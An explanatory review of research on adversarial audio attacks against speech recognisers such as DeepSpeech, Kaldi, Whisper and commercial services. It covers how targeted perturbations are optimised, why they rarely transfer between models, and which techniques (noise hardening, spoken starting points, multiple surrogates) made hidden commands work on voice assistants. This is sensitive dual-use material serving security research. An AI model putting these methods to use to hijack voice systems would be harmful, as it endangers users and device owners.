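# What makes adversarial attacks on speech recognition hard to transfer: MFCC features, recurrent networks and output size

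## How does a speech recogniser work, and what does it mean for an attack to transfer?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Most recognisers today are neural networks and, like other neural networks, can be attacked through small changes to their input. An attacker can add a faint, carefully computed signal, called a perturbation, to a recording so that the network transcribes it wrongly, sometimes as a sentence the attacker chose, while a human listener notices little or nothing. The altered recording is called an adversarial example.

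An adversarial example made to fool one image model will often fool another. This happens less often with speech recognisers, especially when the attacker wants the model to output a particular sentence. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues studied the parts of a simple recogniser one at a time and reported six factors that change how often such attacks transfer: the type of input, MFCC feature extraction, recurrent networks, sequential output, vocabulary size and output length. Most of these are parts of a standard speech recognition pipeline.

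### From waveform to text

Suppose somebody takes one second to say "hello bob". At the usual rate of 16,000 samples a second, the recording is a list of 16,000 numbers.

The first stage, the front end, cuts this list into short overlapping frames and computes a few features for each. The classic features are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact, hand-designed description of how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. Attack researchers have often worked with DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that DeepSpeech uses 50 frames a second, and the documentation of OpenVINO, a toolkit for running such models, lists 26 coefficients per frame, so the front end reduces each second of audio from 16,000 numbers to 1,300.

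The next stage is the network, which has five hidden layers in Mozilla's *DeepSpeech Model*. The first layer takes in each frame together with its nine neighbours on each side. The fourth is recurrent, so it carries a hidden state forward from each frame to the next, and the output at any moment can depend on everything earlier in the recording. For every frame, the network gives a probability to each of 29 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no new letter.

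Taking one symbol per frame gives a string with repeated letters. Abdullah and colleagues give the example "hheellllo bbbboooob", which the last stage merges into "hello bob". The usual merging rule comes from connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training loss for audio that has no labels showing when each letter occurs. The rule merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so applied strictly it would turn this string into "helo bob". *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains that a double letter is kept only if a blank separates the two letters, so a real model has to produce something like "hheell-lo bbbboooob", with the hyphen as the blank.

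Many strings merge into the same text. With only three frames, five of them give "hi": hhi, hii, -hi, h-i and hi-. The probability of one string is the product of its symbols' probabilities, frame by frame, and the probability of a text is the sum over all the strings that merge into it:

> P(text) = Σ over strings that merge into the text of Π over frames P(symbol at that frame)

The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, so it is small when the model assigns the text a high probability. Both training and attacks use it. A greedy decoder produces a transcription by taking the most likely symbol at each frame and merging the result, while a beam search tracks several candidate strings and picks the most likely text among them.

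The name DeepSpeech refers to more than one system. The original, described in *Deep Speech* (2014), took spectrograms as input, not MFCCs, and its recurrent layer ran both forwards and backwards in time. Mozilla's version has the same 29 symbols but uses MFCCs and a forward-running LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network with a more elaborate hidden state.

### Two later designs

wav2vec 2.0, from Facebook AI, does without hand-designed features. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, feed the raw waveform into seven blocks of convolutions, which are small filters that slide along the signal and whose shape the network learns from data. A new vector comes out about every 20 milliseconds, and each one covers 25 milliseconds of sound. The vectors go into a transformer, a network that relates every position in the recording to every other position directly and has no hidden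 state to pass along. Most of the learning happens on audio without transcripts, by predicting hidden parts of it. Only afterwards does the model learn to write, through a small output layer over characters and the same CTC loss as before. "Hello bob" would still come out as a string of per-frame letters in need of merging.

Whisper, from OpenAI, changes the other end of the pipeline. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Its front end is hand-designed: a log-mel spectrogram, essentially the MFCC description before its last compression step, with 80 frequency channels and a new frame every 10 milliseconds. One transformer, the encoder, turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors. A second one, the decoder, writes the transcription from left to right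 in word pieces. *Transfer Learning from Whisper for Microscopic Intelligibility Prediction* (2024) gives the example of "enjoyed", which Whisper can write as "enjoy" followed by "ed". Each piece depends on the audio and on all the pieces before it:

> P(text | audio) = Π over t of P(piece t | pieces before t, audio)

No symbol belongs to any particular frame, and there is nothing to merge.

| Model | Front end | Network | Output units |
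|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech (Mozilla) | 26 MFCCs per frame, 50 frames a second | Five hidden layers, one of them recurrent (LSTM) | 29 symbols (letters, space, apostrophe, blank), one per frame, merged by CTC |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Raw waveform through seven learned convolution blocks, about 49 vectors a second | Transformer with 12 or 24 blocks | 29 character tokens and a word boundary, one per frame, merged by CTC |
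| Whisper | Log-mel spectrogram, 80 channels, 100 frames a second | Transformer encoder and transformer decoder | More than 50,000 word pieces, written one after another |

Wav2vec 2.0 has no MFCCs or recurrent layer but still uses letters and CTC. Whisper has no recurrent layer, CTC or letter outputs but still uses a hand-designed front end. If an attack works on one of these models and fails on another, several design differences could explain the result, as could the training data. Comparing the models can suggest which part matters, but isolating its effect takes an experiment that changes only that part.

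### What the attacker optimises

*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, sorts attacks by their goal. When a recogniser would correctly transcribe a recording as LOCK, an untargeted attack succeeds if the output is anything else. A targeted attack succeeds only if the output is the target phrase, such as OPEN, that the attacker chose in advance. Some targets are closer to the original than others, and the survey suggests that LOCK may be easier to turn into CLOCK than into OPEN.

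Researchers disagree about how much untargeted attacks matter. Carlini and Wagner thought them usually uninteresting for speech, since making a system write "sentense" for "sentence" does little for an attacker. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) study these attacks in *TransferBreaker*, with voice control in cars and large transcription services in mind. The two views are compatible because "untargeted" covers everything from one misspelling to a transcript with almost every word wrong.

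Most targeted attacks solve some version of the same problem:

> find the perturbation δ that minimises ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + c · ‖δ‖²

Here x is the original recording, f the recogniser, t the target phrase and ℓ the loss, which for DeepSpeech can be the CTC loss. The first term is small when the model gives the target phrase a high probability. The second term penalises large perturbations, and the constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation quiet and making the attack succeed. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) adds a hard limit on how much any single audio sample can change. For an untargeted attack, t becomes the correct transcription and the first term changes sign, so the optimiser increases the loss.

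The problem is solvable because every step from waveform to loss is differentiable, including the MFCC stage. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each of the 16,000 samples would affect the loss. The attacker adjusts all the samples accordingly and repeats the process. These are called optimisation attacks. Abdullah and colleagues distinguish them from signal-processing attacks, which need no gradients from the model and exploit differences between what the front end keeps and what the human ear picks up.

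Optimisation works very well when the attacker has full access to the model. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong target phrases for each, and made DeepSpeech output every phrase exactly.

### Surrogates, victims and hidden weights

That result requires the model's weights, which commercial operators seldom publish. Abdullah and colleagues call the construction of systems such as Alexa and Siri "a closely guarded trade secret". An attacker can instead estimate the gradient by sending the system many slightly different recordings, but most proprietary services charge for each query, and the number of queries can expose the attacker.

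Transfer would avoid the queries. The attacker makes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and then plays the recording to the victim model. If the attack succeeds there too, it has transferred. Whether secrecy protects a deployed recogniser therefore depends a good deal on how often attacks transfer.

The question has become more practical as developers build on public models. Nafez and colleagues describe organisations that take a model such as Whisper, fine-tune it on their own data and keep the result private. An attacker can still download the original public model, which is an unusually close surrogate for the private one.

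Small differences between surrogate and victim can matter. When Carlini and Wagner refined their attack to make the perturbations quieter, they tuned it to greedy decoding. When the same network, with the same weights, used a beam search instead, its transcriptions were often closer to the target phrase than the original had been, but did not match it exactly.

### Two numbers: word error rate and signal-to-noise ratio

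Word error rate (WER) is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the correct text into the model's output, divided by the number of words in the correct text. If the model outputs "yellow bob" for "hello bob", one of the two words is wrong, so the WER is 50%. If an attack makes it output "open the door" instead, there are two substitutions and one insertion for the same two words, so the WER is 150%.

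Differences of style, such as spelling and formatting, also count as errors. Radford and colleagues standardised these before scoring, which alone cut WER by up to half on several datasets. A WER under attack therefore means little without the same model's WER on clean recordings, scored in the same way.

Olivier and colleagues derive two success rates from WER. The targeted success rate is 1 minus the WER measured against the target phrase, or zero if the result is negative. The untargeted success rate is the WER measured against the correct text, capped at 100%. If the target is "open the door" and the victim transcribes "open a door", one word in three is wrong, so the targeted success rate is 67%. Carlini and Wagner, who counted only exact matches, would have recorded a failure. An average targeted success rate of 50% could mean that half the recordings produced the exact target phrase,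 or that every recording produced only half the target words. Scores from studies that use different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

Loudness has its own measure. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the perturbation on a logarithmic scale:

> SNR = 10 · log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²) decibels

Each 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. At an SNR of 30 dB, the average in Olivier and colleagues' main experiment, the perturbation has a thousandth of the power of the speech and about 3% of its amplitude. Nafez and colleagues require at least 27 dB, which allows the perturbation about twice as much power. Carlini and Wagner report a mean of −31 dB for their first attack, but this compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording. Speech has pauses and sharp peaks, unlike a perturbation spread evenly over the recording,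 so −31 dB on their scale will usually correspond to an SNR below 31 dB, by an amount that depends on the recording.

### Why anything transfers at all

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the observation that over a small enough distance, any smooth loss is nearly a straight slope. Write g for the gradient of the victim's loss at the original recording. Then adding a perturbation δ changes that loss by roughly

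> δ · g = ‖δ‖ · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the victim's gradient. The attacker controls the first factor, the size of the perturbation, and pays for it in audible noise. The second is the steepness of the victim's loss, a property of the victim alone. The third is the overlap in direction. Since the attacker built δ by following the surrogate's gradient, cos θ is in effect a measure of how far the two models are sensitive to the same changes in the sound. (In a targeted attack the perturbation points down the slope of the loss on the target phrase, so the sign flips and the rest stays.)

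When the surrogate and victim are the same model, the cosine is 1 and the attack has its full effect. At a cosine of 0.1, the attack has a tenth of that effect. To compensate, the attacker would need ten times the amplitude, a 20 dB increase that would take a quiet perturbation 30 dB below the speech to a clearly audible 10 dB below it. Two unrelated directions in a space of 16,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.008, so an attack between models with nothing in common would have less than a hundredth of its full effect. Appreciable transfer at the same loudness is therefore a sign that the two models have learned to depend on some of the same details of the signal.

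Demontis and colleagues found that attacks tended to transfer better when they were made on simpler surrogates, whose loss changes less when they are retrained on a fresh sample of data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may settle into a dip or peak that exists only in that one model.

Their experiments used two-class classifiers on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. Nafez and colleagues apply the same first-order expansion to speech, for untargeted attacks on fine-tuned models. A large overlap is plausible in that setting because the private model began as a copy of the public one.

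The approximation leaves out more for targeted attacks. It treats the loss as linear over one small step, but making a recogniser output a new sentence can take thousands of steps, over which the loss curves. It also predicts only a change in loss, and the transcription doesn't change until another text becomes more likely than the current one. A perturbation can make "open the door" a million times more likely than before while the victim model still outputs "hello bob". An untargeted attack succeeds if any other text becomes more likely than the correct one, whereas a targeted attack must make one particular text the most likely of all, without access to the victim's gradients.

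## Do targeted attacks fail to transfer between speech recognisers?

Researchers suspected early on that targeted attacks fail to transfer. In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Zeng, Su and colleagues tried to fool two neighbouring releases of DeepSpeech, 0.1.0 and 0.1.1, by running a second attack on the output of a first. None of the results fooled both. The failure seemed dependable enough to use as the basis for a detector, in which several recognisers transcribe the same recording and a classifier flags it if the transcripts differ too much. The detector was 99.88% accurate on the attacks of the time.

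Abdullah and colleagues later ran a much larger test, reported in the appendix to their *SoK* survey. They also emailed the researchers behind the published attacks. Those behind eight optimisation attacks replied that they had not tested transfer and did not expect it to work.

### Nine copies of one recogniser

Abdullah and colleagues gave their attacker nearly every advantage. They trained nine DeepSpeech models on LibriSpeech, a public collection of read audiobooks, with the same architecture, settings and split of the data. Only the random seed differed, the number that fixes a network's random starting weights. Each model reached a WER of about 8%. For an even easier case they trained again with the seed held constant too. (The text of the appendix mentions nine such models, the notes to its tables only one.)

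The experiment used 98 recordings from the LibriSpeech test set that every model transcribed correctly, and 11 target phrases, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for 1,000 steps on each combination. It produced 17,243 adversarial examples, including quiet ones that barely fooled the surrogate and louder ones that the surrogate transcribed as the target phrase with a confidence above 0.9. None made any victim model output the target phrase, even when the victim shared the surrogate's seed. The phrase did not appear among the victims' ten most likely transcriptions either.

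The Carlini-Wagner attack tends to stop once the surrogate outputs the target transcription, so its examples might have been too weak to transfer. Abdullah and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with projected gradient descent, which continues optimising the perturbation after that point and clips it to a fixed limit (5% here). They made about 240,000 examples this way, all with a confidence above 0.9, and again none transferred.

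The totals overstate the evidence. The 98 recordings and 11 phrases make 1,078 combinations, so the first experiment has about 16 examples of each, saved at different steps of the same run. If each combination counts as one trial, zero successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which for an attacker is practically never. But the result covers only one recogniser design, one dataset and two closely related attacks. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) keeps its claim suitably narrow, saying that "current targeted optimization attacks" cannot achieve transfer on this kind of model.

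Abdullah and colleagues attribute the failure to transfer to the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train the models. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and because computer arithmetic rounds, a different order gives a slightly different sum. These differences grow over two days of training, so two models that start with identical weights end up with different boundaries between transcriptions. If they are right, an attacker would have to know every setting of the victim's training and also predict its randomness.

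That explains why two models trained with the same seed differ, but not why the difference harms the attack so much, since image models are also trained on GPUs and attacks transfer between them. Abdullah and colleagues conclude from the second experiment that the difficulty comes from "some inherent property of ASRs", but they don't identify the property.

### A shorter distance to the target

Abdullah and colleagues then made the attacker's task as easy as they could. They repeated the attack using the model's second and third most likely transcriptions as target phrases. A recogniser that transcribes a recording as "Mary had a little lamb" also gives some probability to other texts, and the second most likely might be "Mary belittled a lamb".

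Some examples did transfer in this test. With the second most likely text as the target, 6.5% of the low-confidence examples and 40% of the high-confidence ones succeeded on the victim. With the third most likely, the rates fell to 3% and 31%. Abdullah and colleagues stress that 6.5% is low for a target that hardly differs from the original, and they treat the results as an upper limit on the success an attacker could expect with a phrase like "open the door".

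The same figures do not fit the GPU explanation well. Training was just as random here as in the first experiment, yet up to 40% of the examples transferred. Randomness seems to leave the victim's boundary near the surrogate's, so an example that goes well past the surrogate's boundary has a fair chance of crossing the victim's too. Confidence also mattered more than the choice of target. Moving from low to high confidence multiplied the success rate by six or more, whereas moving from the second to the third most likely text cut it by a quarter to a half.

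Abdullah and colleagues also found that when the target was the surrogate's second most likely text, it appeared in the victim's top ten 68% of the time, and when it was the third, 63% of the time. These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, because the models had learned from the same data and many victims probably had these texts in their top ten before the attack.

### The rebuttal

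Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, reached the opposite conclusion at about the same time. They suspected that the failed examples had fitted the surrogate too closely. They ran the same Carlini-Wagner attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 but added a technique from attacks played through loudspeakers. The technique makes a perturbation robust to noise and confines it to a frequency band, here 200 to 4,000 Hz.

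They used two-second song clips as carriers. Each attack ran for 1,500 steps, and they saved the audio every ten steps, which gave 150 candidates per phrase. They then tested the candidates that fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0 on versions 0.2.0 and 0.3.0 and on Microsoft's commercial speech service, whose design and training data they did not know.

| Target phrase | Fooled the surrogate | Of these, fooled DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Fooled Microsoft's API | Fooled Microsoft's website | SNR (dB) |
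|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 | 90 | 4.9 to 12.2 |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 | 71 | 5.1 to 6.2 |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 5.3 to 8.5 |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 | 3 | 3.9 to 7.3 |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 | 69 | 4.9 to 9.3 |

The counts for version 0.3.0 were within one example of those for 0.2.0. These results show that gradient-based targeted attacks can sometimes transfer, even to a system that shares no known ancestry with the surrogate, but they may not support a stronger claim.

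Chen and colleagues tried ten phrases, and the table lists the five that worked. For the others they got only fragments, such as "to my home" for "navigate to my home" and "one one" for "call nine one one". The attack therefore succeeded for half the phrases, which is a more useful measure than the 120 out of 141 examples that fooled Microsoft's recogniser. Those 141 examples are snapshots of one run on one clip, so they don't show that an attacker would succeed 85% of the time.

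The scoring was lenient as well. An example counted as a success on DeepSpeech if the phrase appeared in the top ten transcriptions, and on Microsoft's API if it appeared in the top five. DeepSpeech also tended to miss the first word of a phrase, so Chen and colleagues put "hey" in front and left it out of the scoring. The top-five rule may explain why "open the website" worked 30 times on the API and only 3 times on the website, if the website shows only the best transcription. But lenient scoring cannot explain the whole disagreement, because in the 2021 experiment that found no transfer, the target phrases were not in the top ten either.

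Loudness is the more serious problem. At an SNR of 5 dB, the perturbation has about a third of the song's power and 56% of its amplitude. Relative to the song, its amplitude is 18 times that of a perturbation at 30 dB. On the first-order estimate, a perturbation that loud needs a cosine of only about 0.06 with the right direction to move the victim's loss as far as a 30 dB perturbation that points exactly that way.

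A loud perturbation may also work simply because it contains audible speech. In *Devil's Whisper*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) mixed ordinary synthetic speech into songs, without optimising it, and played the result to four voice assistants. When the speech was between about 1 dB louder than the song and 7 dB quieter, the assistants carried out the command in 2 to 9 of 10 attempts, depending on the command. When the speech was 9 to 14 dB quieter than the song, none of the seven commands they tried worked.

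Most of the rebuttal's range, 4 to 12 dB, lies where plain speech either worked or was close to working, as do all the "how is the weather" examples. Only the quieter examples of "where is my car" and "turn off the light" reach levels at which plain speech failed, and the published ranges don't show which examples fooled Microsoft. The comparison is rough because the assistants heard the commands through a loudspeaker in a room, while Microsoft's service received a clean file. But a clean file should make plain speech easier to recognise. Without a plain-speech control for the 2021 examples, nobody can tell how much of their success depended on optimisation.

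### Weak features and hurried words

Chen and colleagues think the zero result arose because Abdullah and colleagues' examples carried weak features of the target phrase, and these features were enough to fool one model but had little effect on any other. If so, the design of speech recognisers need not be what prevented transfer.

Part of the argument is that an attack can produce the right text with timing that no speaker could match. Under the CTC merging rule, the strings "wweeaa--tthherrr--" and "w-ea-ther" both become "weather". DeepSpeech produced the first from a synthetic female voice. The second fits the word into about 120 milliseconds, faster than anyone can say it. The CTC loss hardly penalises this, because it lets an optimiser raise the probability of whichever matching string is easiest to reach on that model. The resulting sound has the right symbols in the right order but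 does not resemble speech, so a recogniser that divides time up differently need not transcribe it as "weather".

To support this, Chen and colleagues compared the frame-by-frame output for "weather" in two synthetic voices and six adversarial examples. Examples built on one-second and two-second clips matched the timing of the voices more closely than examples built on four-second clips. Two-second clips also gave the best transfer, so the team used them.

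Eight strings for a single word are weak evidence, and the experiment changed the clip's length as well as its timing. Chen and colleagues say only that alignment may affect transfer and leave the question to future work. But the idea fits the easier test by Abdullah and colleagues fairly well. An attack that turns "Mary had a little lamb" into "Mary belittled a lamb" starts from a person's voice, which already contains most of the target's sounds at a natural pace. An attack that produces "Open the door" has to create all of them. The GPU account gives little reason to expect such a large gap between the two cases.

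### From Kaldi to iFlytek

Before 2021 the best-known case of transfer came from a different kind of recogniser. *CommanderSong* (2018) describes an attack that hides commands in songs. Its target was Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method for following a sequence of sounds. Some of the examples also worked on two products of iFlytek, a large Chinese speech company. "Open the door" and "good night" scored 100% on both products, while "airplane mode on" scored 66% on one and zero on the other. Elsewhere in the paper, the success rate is the share of the command's words that the system recognised. If the same measure applies here, 66% means two words out of three, which would be a failure if an exact match were required.

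These examples were loud even by the standards of the rebuttal. They came from a version of the attack that adds random noise during optimisation so that the command survives playback in a room. All the examples of this type with a published SNR were below 2 dB, which means the perturbation has more than 60% of the song's power. No listener in a survey could make out a word of the commands, although about two thirds noticed something abnormal.

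The iFlytek result has two proposed explanations. Abdullah and colleagues think iFlytek was probably running a fine-tuned version of the same pre-trained Kaldi model, as they say it had done before. The example would then have transferred from a model to a fine-tuned version of it, which is easier than transfer between unrelated systems and is little evidence about it. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the random noise, because an example that works under many distortions has to rely on robust features of the command, and other recognisers respond to those features too.

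Other experiments cast doubt on both readings. Zeng and colleagues changed one setting of the original Kaldi model, the rate at which it samples frames, and the *CommanderSong* examples stopped working. If so small a change can break the attack, descent from the same model does not guarantee transfer. The result also fits the alignment hypothesis, since the setting alters the model's timing. Against the second reading, *CommanderSong* reports that its examples, including the noise-hardened ones, failed on DeepSpeech when fed to it directly. *Devil's Whisper* also reports no successes when the attack was retested on eight commands for Google, Microsoft and Amazon assistants, with ten attempts at each.

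*CommanderSong* produced recordings that each fooled both Kaldi and DeepSpeech, by running the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten finished adversarial examples. This method uses gradients from both models, whereas a transfer attack usually targets a model whose gradients the attacker doesn't use. When Zeng and colleagues tried the same method, their recordings fooled DeepSpeech but no longer fooled Kaldi.

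*CommanderSong* has mixed evidence on whether these loud perturbations are just speech. When the researchers replaced the song with silence, the result sounded much like the spoken command, and adding more noise during optimisation made the examples resemble the command more closely. But when they subtracted the song and played the perturbation alone, the recogniser did not recognise the command, because the perturbation relied on parts of the song.

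*Devil's Whisper* improved the attack on Kaldi by averaging gradients over successive steps, and tested ten commands on each of several commercial services. Without using any information from those services, the attack succeeded with all ten commands on Google's model for phone calls, none on Google's model for voice commands, two on Microsoft's service, three on IBM's and one on Amazon's. Google's model for video gave results similar to those of the phone-call model, so the Kaldi model's use of the telephone rate, 8,000 samples a second, may not be why the attack worked so well on the phone-call model.

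The paper's headline figure, success on 98% of commands on commercial devices, comes from a second method. The team sent about 1,500 queries to each victim's speech service, trained a small imitation of the service on the answers, and generated attacks by alternating between the imitation and Kaldi, checking candidates against the service as they went. This attack is practical, but its success rate depends on what the attacker learns by querying the victim. Transfer alone succeeded on 26% of commands on these devices.

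### With loudness and scoring held fixed

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested transfer with a quieter perturbation and no queries to the target systems. They attacked the speech services of Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI with ten commands, and counted a single wrong word as a failure. Their method, ZQ-Attack, succeeded with all ten commands on all four services at an average SNR of about 22 dB, where the perturbation has about 8% of the song's amplitude. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which they ran as a baseline, succeeded with none. They also tried ZQ-Attack against the detector of Zeng and colleagues, which compared transcripts from up to four recognisers, and every command still evaded it.

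ZQ-Attack starts from a synthetic voice speaking the command. It searches for the lowest volume and the best place in the song at which every surrogate still transcribes the command correctly, then optimises the perturbation on four surrogates of different designs. Fang and colleagues attribute earlier failures to overfitting to one surrogate. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) agrees, but criticises the audio quality of ZQ-Attack's output. With only one surrogate, the attack still succeeded 81% of the time, though the perturbation was about 5 dB louder. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from something other than the variety of surrogates, plausibly the spoken starting point, which gives the perturbation the natural timing that Chen and colleagues found missing.

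A command counted as a success if at least one of the examples made for it worked, so an attacker who can play only one recording should expect a lower success rate. The perturbation is also still partly audible as speech. Listeners who heard the examples twice over headphones recognised 23% of the commands. The result still compares favourably with earlier zero-query attacks. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reports an average success rate of 52% for one such attack on five voice assistants at 9.65 dB.

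The two sides of the 2021 dispute agree more on the evidence than their conclusions suggest. Neither has an example of the plain Carlini-Wagner attack transferring an arbitrary phrase to another recogniser, and Fang and colleagues found none either. Chen and colleagues got their transfers with a modified attack, at an SNR of 4 to 12 dB. Abdullah and colleagues describe their examples only as having high or low distortion and give no SNR, so nobody can tell whether the noise in their high-distortion examples was as loud as in Chen and colleagues' examples.

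Researchers still disagree about why targeted attacks are hard to transfer. Abdullah and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the recognisers, whose decision boundaries differ so much between training runs that a target phrase far from the original will not transfer. Chen and colleagues think the problem is the attack, which relies on features that other models would not recognise. Olivier and colleagues suggest a third possible cause, the huge number of sentences that a target phrase has to outscore. The success of ZQ-Attack supports Chen and colleagues' general view that the choice of attack matters, since it is a different attack and did transfer under a strict test of success.

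It doesn't settle the question for DeepSpeech, which was not among the systems attacked. Settling it would require testing an attack with natural timing on the nine DeepSpeech models, at a stated SNR and with exact matching. The results might not fully support Chen and colleagues, because in the rebuttal's own table "open the website" and "turn off the light" fooled Microsoft's unrelated system but never DeepSpeech 0.2.0 or 0.3.0, the surrogate's direct successors. If that pattern held, DeepSpeech would be unusually hard to fool, and the reason would have to lie in its components, which the 2022 ablation examined.

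## How was the effect of each component on transfer measured?

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system at a time and measures what changes. Abdullah and colleagues first tried this on DeepSpeech, but it couldn't show the effect of any component because no targeted attack transferred, either from the intact recogniser or after they removed or changed a component. They then trained several copies of wav2letter, a full-size recogniser built from convolutions with no recurrent layer, but again no targeted attack transferred.

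Their explanation is that a recogniser with millions of weights, trained on long sentences with a huge vocabulary, is complex enough to keep transfer at 0% by itself, so removing one other obstacle makes no visible difference. They therefore built a recogniser small enough for some attacks to transfer.

### A recogniser for nine words

Earlier research, mostly on image classifiers, had linked transfer to eleven factors, any of which could have hidden the effect of a component. Six concern the models: their architecture, accuracy, complexity, gradient smoothness and number of output labels, and how often their predictions agree. Four concern the attack: its type, the number of steps, the perturbation's frequencies, and the surrogate's confidence in the target. The last is asymmetry, meaning that examples may transfer from model A to model B but not from B to A.

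Abdullah and colleagues designed the experiment to hold these factors constant. They used the spoken digits one to nine from Google's Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings of single words. Their recogniser had the usual pipeline of MFCC features, a recurrent layer, and characters predicted for each frame and then merged into a word. But it had only about 250,000 trainable weights and used a plain recurrent cell, which is simpler than an LSTM. They trained five copies with the same architecture, data, settings and random seed. The copies averaged 95% accuracy and agreed with each other 92% of the time.

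The attack minimises the usual objective but, unlike many published attacks, sets no hard limit on the size of the perturbation. Abdullah and colleagues left out the limit because how an attack limits its perturbation often depends on the model's design, and they wanted an attack that would work on every version of the recogniser.

They used only recordings that all five copies transcribed correctly, and tried to make the surrogate transcribe each digit as each of the other digits. Each attack ran for 500 steps, and they saved the audio every 50 steps. They kept only examples that the surrogate transcribed as the target with a confidence above 0.99. This gave 4,050 adversarial examples, which they tested on the other four copies.

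An example transfers if the surrogate and the victim both output the target. If an attack turns "one" into "seven" on the surrogate and the victim hears "nine", the attack has failed. The transfer rate is the average over all the pairings of surrogate and victim, in both directions, which deals with the asymmetry:

> transfer rate = average over pairs (A, B) of the share of examples made on A that B transcribes as the target

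The transfer rate counts only examples that fool the surrogate, so a component cannot lower it merely by making attacks fail there. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) recommends a similar definition, a conditional probability that counts only attacks that fooled the surrogate on inputs both models originally classified correctly. Without those conditions, the rate would also depend on the models' accuracy and the strength of the attack, which would make rates from different settings hard to compare.

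### The seven rates

For each further experiment, Abdullah and colleagues changed one part of this set-up, trained five new copies and repeated the attack.

| Version of the recogniser | Transfer rate | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (spoken digits, nine words) | 42% | 95% | 92% |
| Images as input | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| No MFCCs (trainable layers instead) | 60% | 95% | 94% |
| No recurrent layer (a convolution instead) | 88% | 94% | 91% |
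| One label for the whole recording | 99% | not stated | not stated |
| 30 words | 19% | 92% | 87% |
| Sequences of four words | 4% | 95% | 86% |

In the control, 42% of attacks transferred between models that shared every setting and could output only nine words. The rest failed even though the surrogate's confidence in the target was almost complete. The control rate was still far above the zero of full-size recognisers, so it could rise or fall when a component changed. Where reported, accuracy hardly differed between versions, so it cannot explain the large differences in transfer.

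### Pictures of digits in a speech recogniser

Five of the six factors are features of speech recognisers that lowered transfer in these experiments, while the sixth, input type, raised transfer when the input was audio.

To test whether sound itself makes attacks hard to transfer, Abdullah and colleagues replaced the recordings with pictures of handwritten digits, each 128 by 128 pixels. They laid the rows of each picture end to end to make a list of 16,384 numbers, about as long as one second of audio, and trained the same pipeline, including the MFCC stage, on these lists. Transfer fell from 42% to 19%. The test therefore gives no reason to think the sound itself is the cause.

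They attribute the fall to how flattening rearranges a picture. Two pixels that touch vertically end up 128 places apart, so the strokes of a digit become a pattern that repeats every 128 numbers. Played as audio at 16,000 samples a second, that pattern would be a buzz at 125 Hz. The MFCC stage analyses the buzz as if it were speech. It discards the exact timing of the waves within a frame, so it probably loses much of the information about where along a row a stroke lies. The recogniser still learned to read the digits with 93% accuracy, even though these features are poorly suited to pictures.

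Image classifiers gave the opposite result. Abdullah and colleagues trained convolutional networks, also with about 250,000 weights, on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They attacked these networks with the basic iterative attack, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and clips the perturbation to a fixed limit. Every adversarial example transferred at both limits they tried. The networks were slightly less accurate than the speech control and agreed with each other less often (94% and 89%), so neither accuracy nor agreement can explain why attacks on them transferred so much better.

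The contrast between 19% and 100% shows that attacks on handwritten digits can transfer very well, so attacks on images are not inherently hard to transfer. It does not show what caused the difference, because the two experiments used different image collections, networks, forms of output and attacks. The MNIST images have only 784 pixels, and only the MNIST attack had a hard limit on its perturbations. "Input type" is therefore a misleading label for the 19% result, which is closer to a measure of the mismatch between flattened images and a front end designed for speech. Training models on audio and on images, both with a learned front end, would separate the effect of input type from the effect of this mismatch.

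Abdullah and colleagues infer that speech recognisers must contain unknown obstacles because the control reached only 42%, while image models reach nearly 100%. But MNIST is an unusually easy image task, and targeted attacks transferred much less often on two harder ones. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran targeted attacks on five classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. An example made on one classifier produced the target label on another in only 0% to 4% of cases, even among the three that were versions of the same design with different depths. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, Olivier and colleagues measured a targeted rate of just over 30%, where chance would give 10%.

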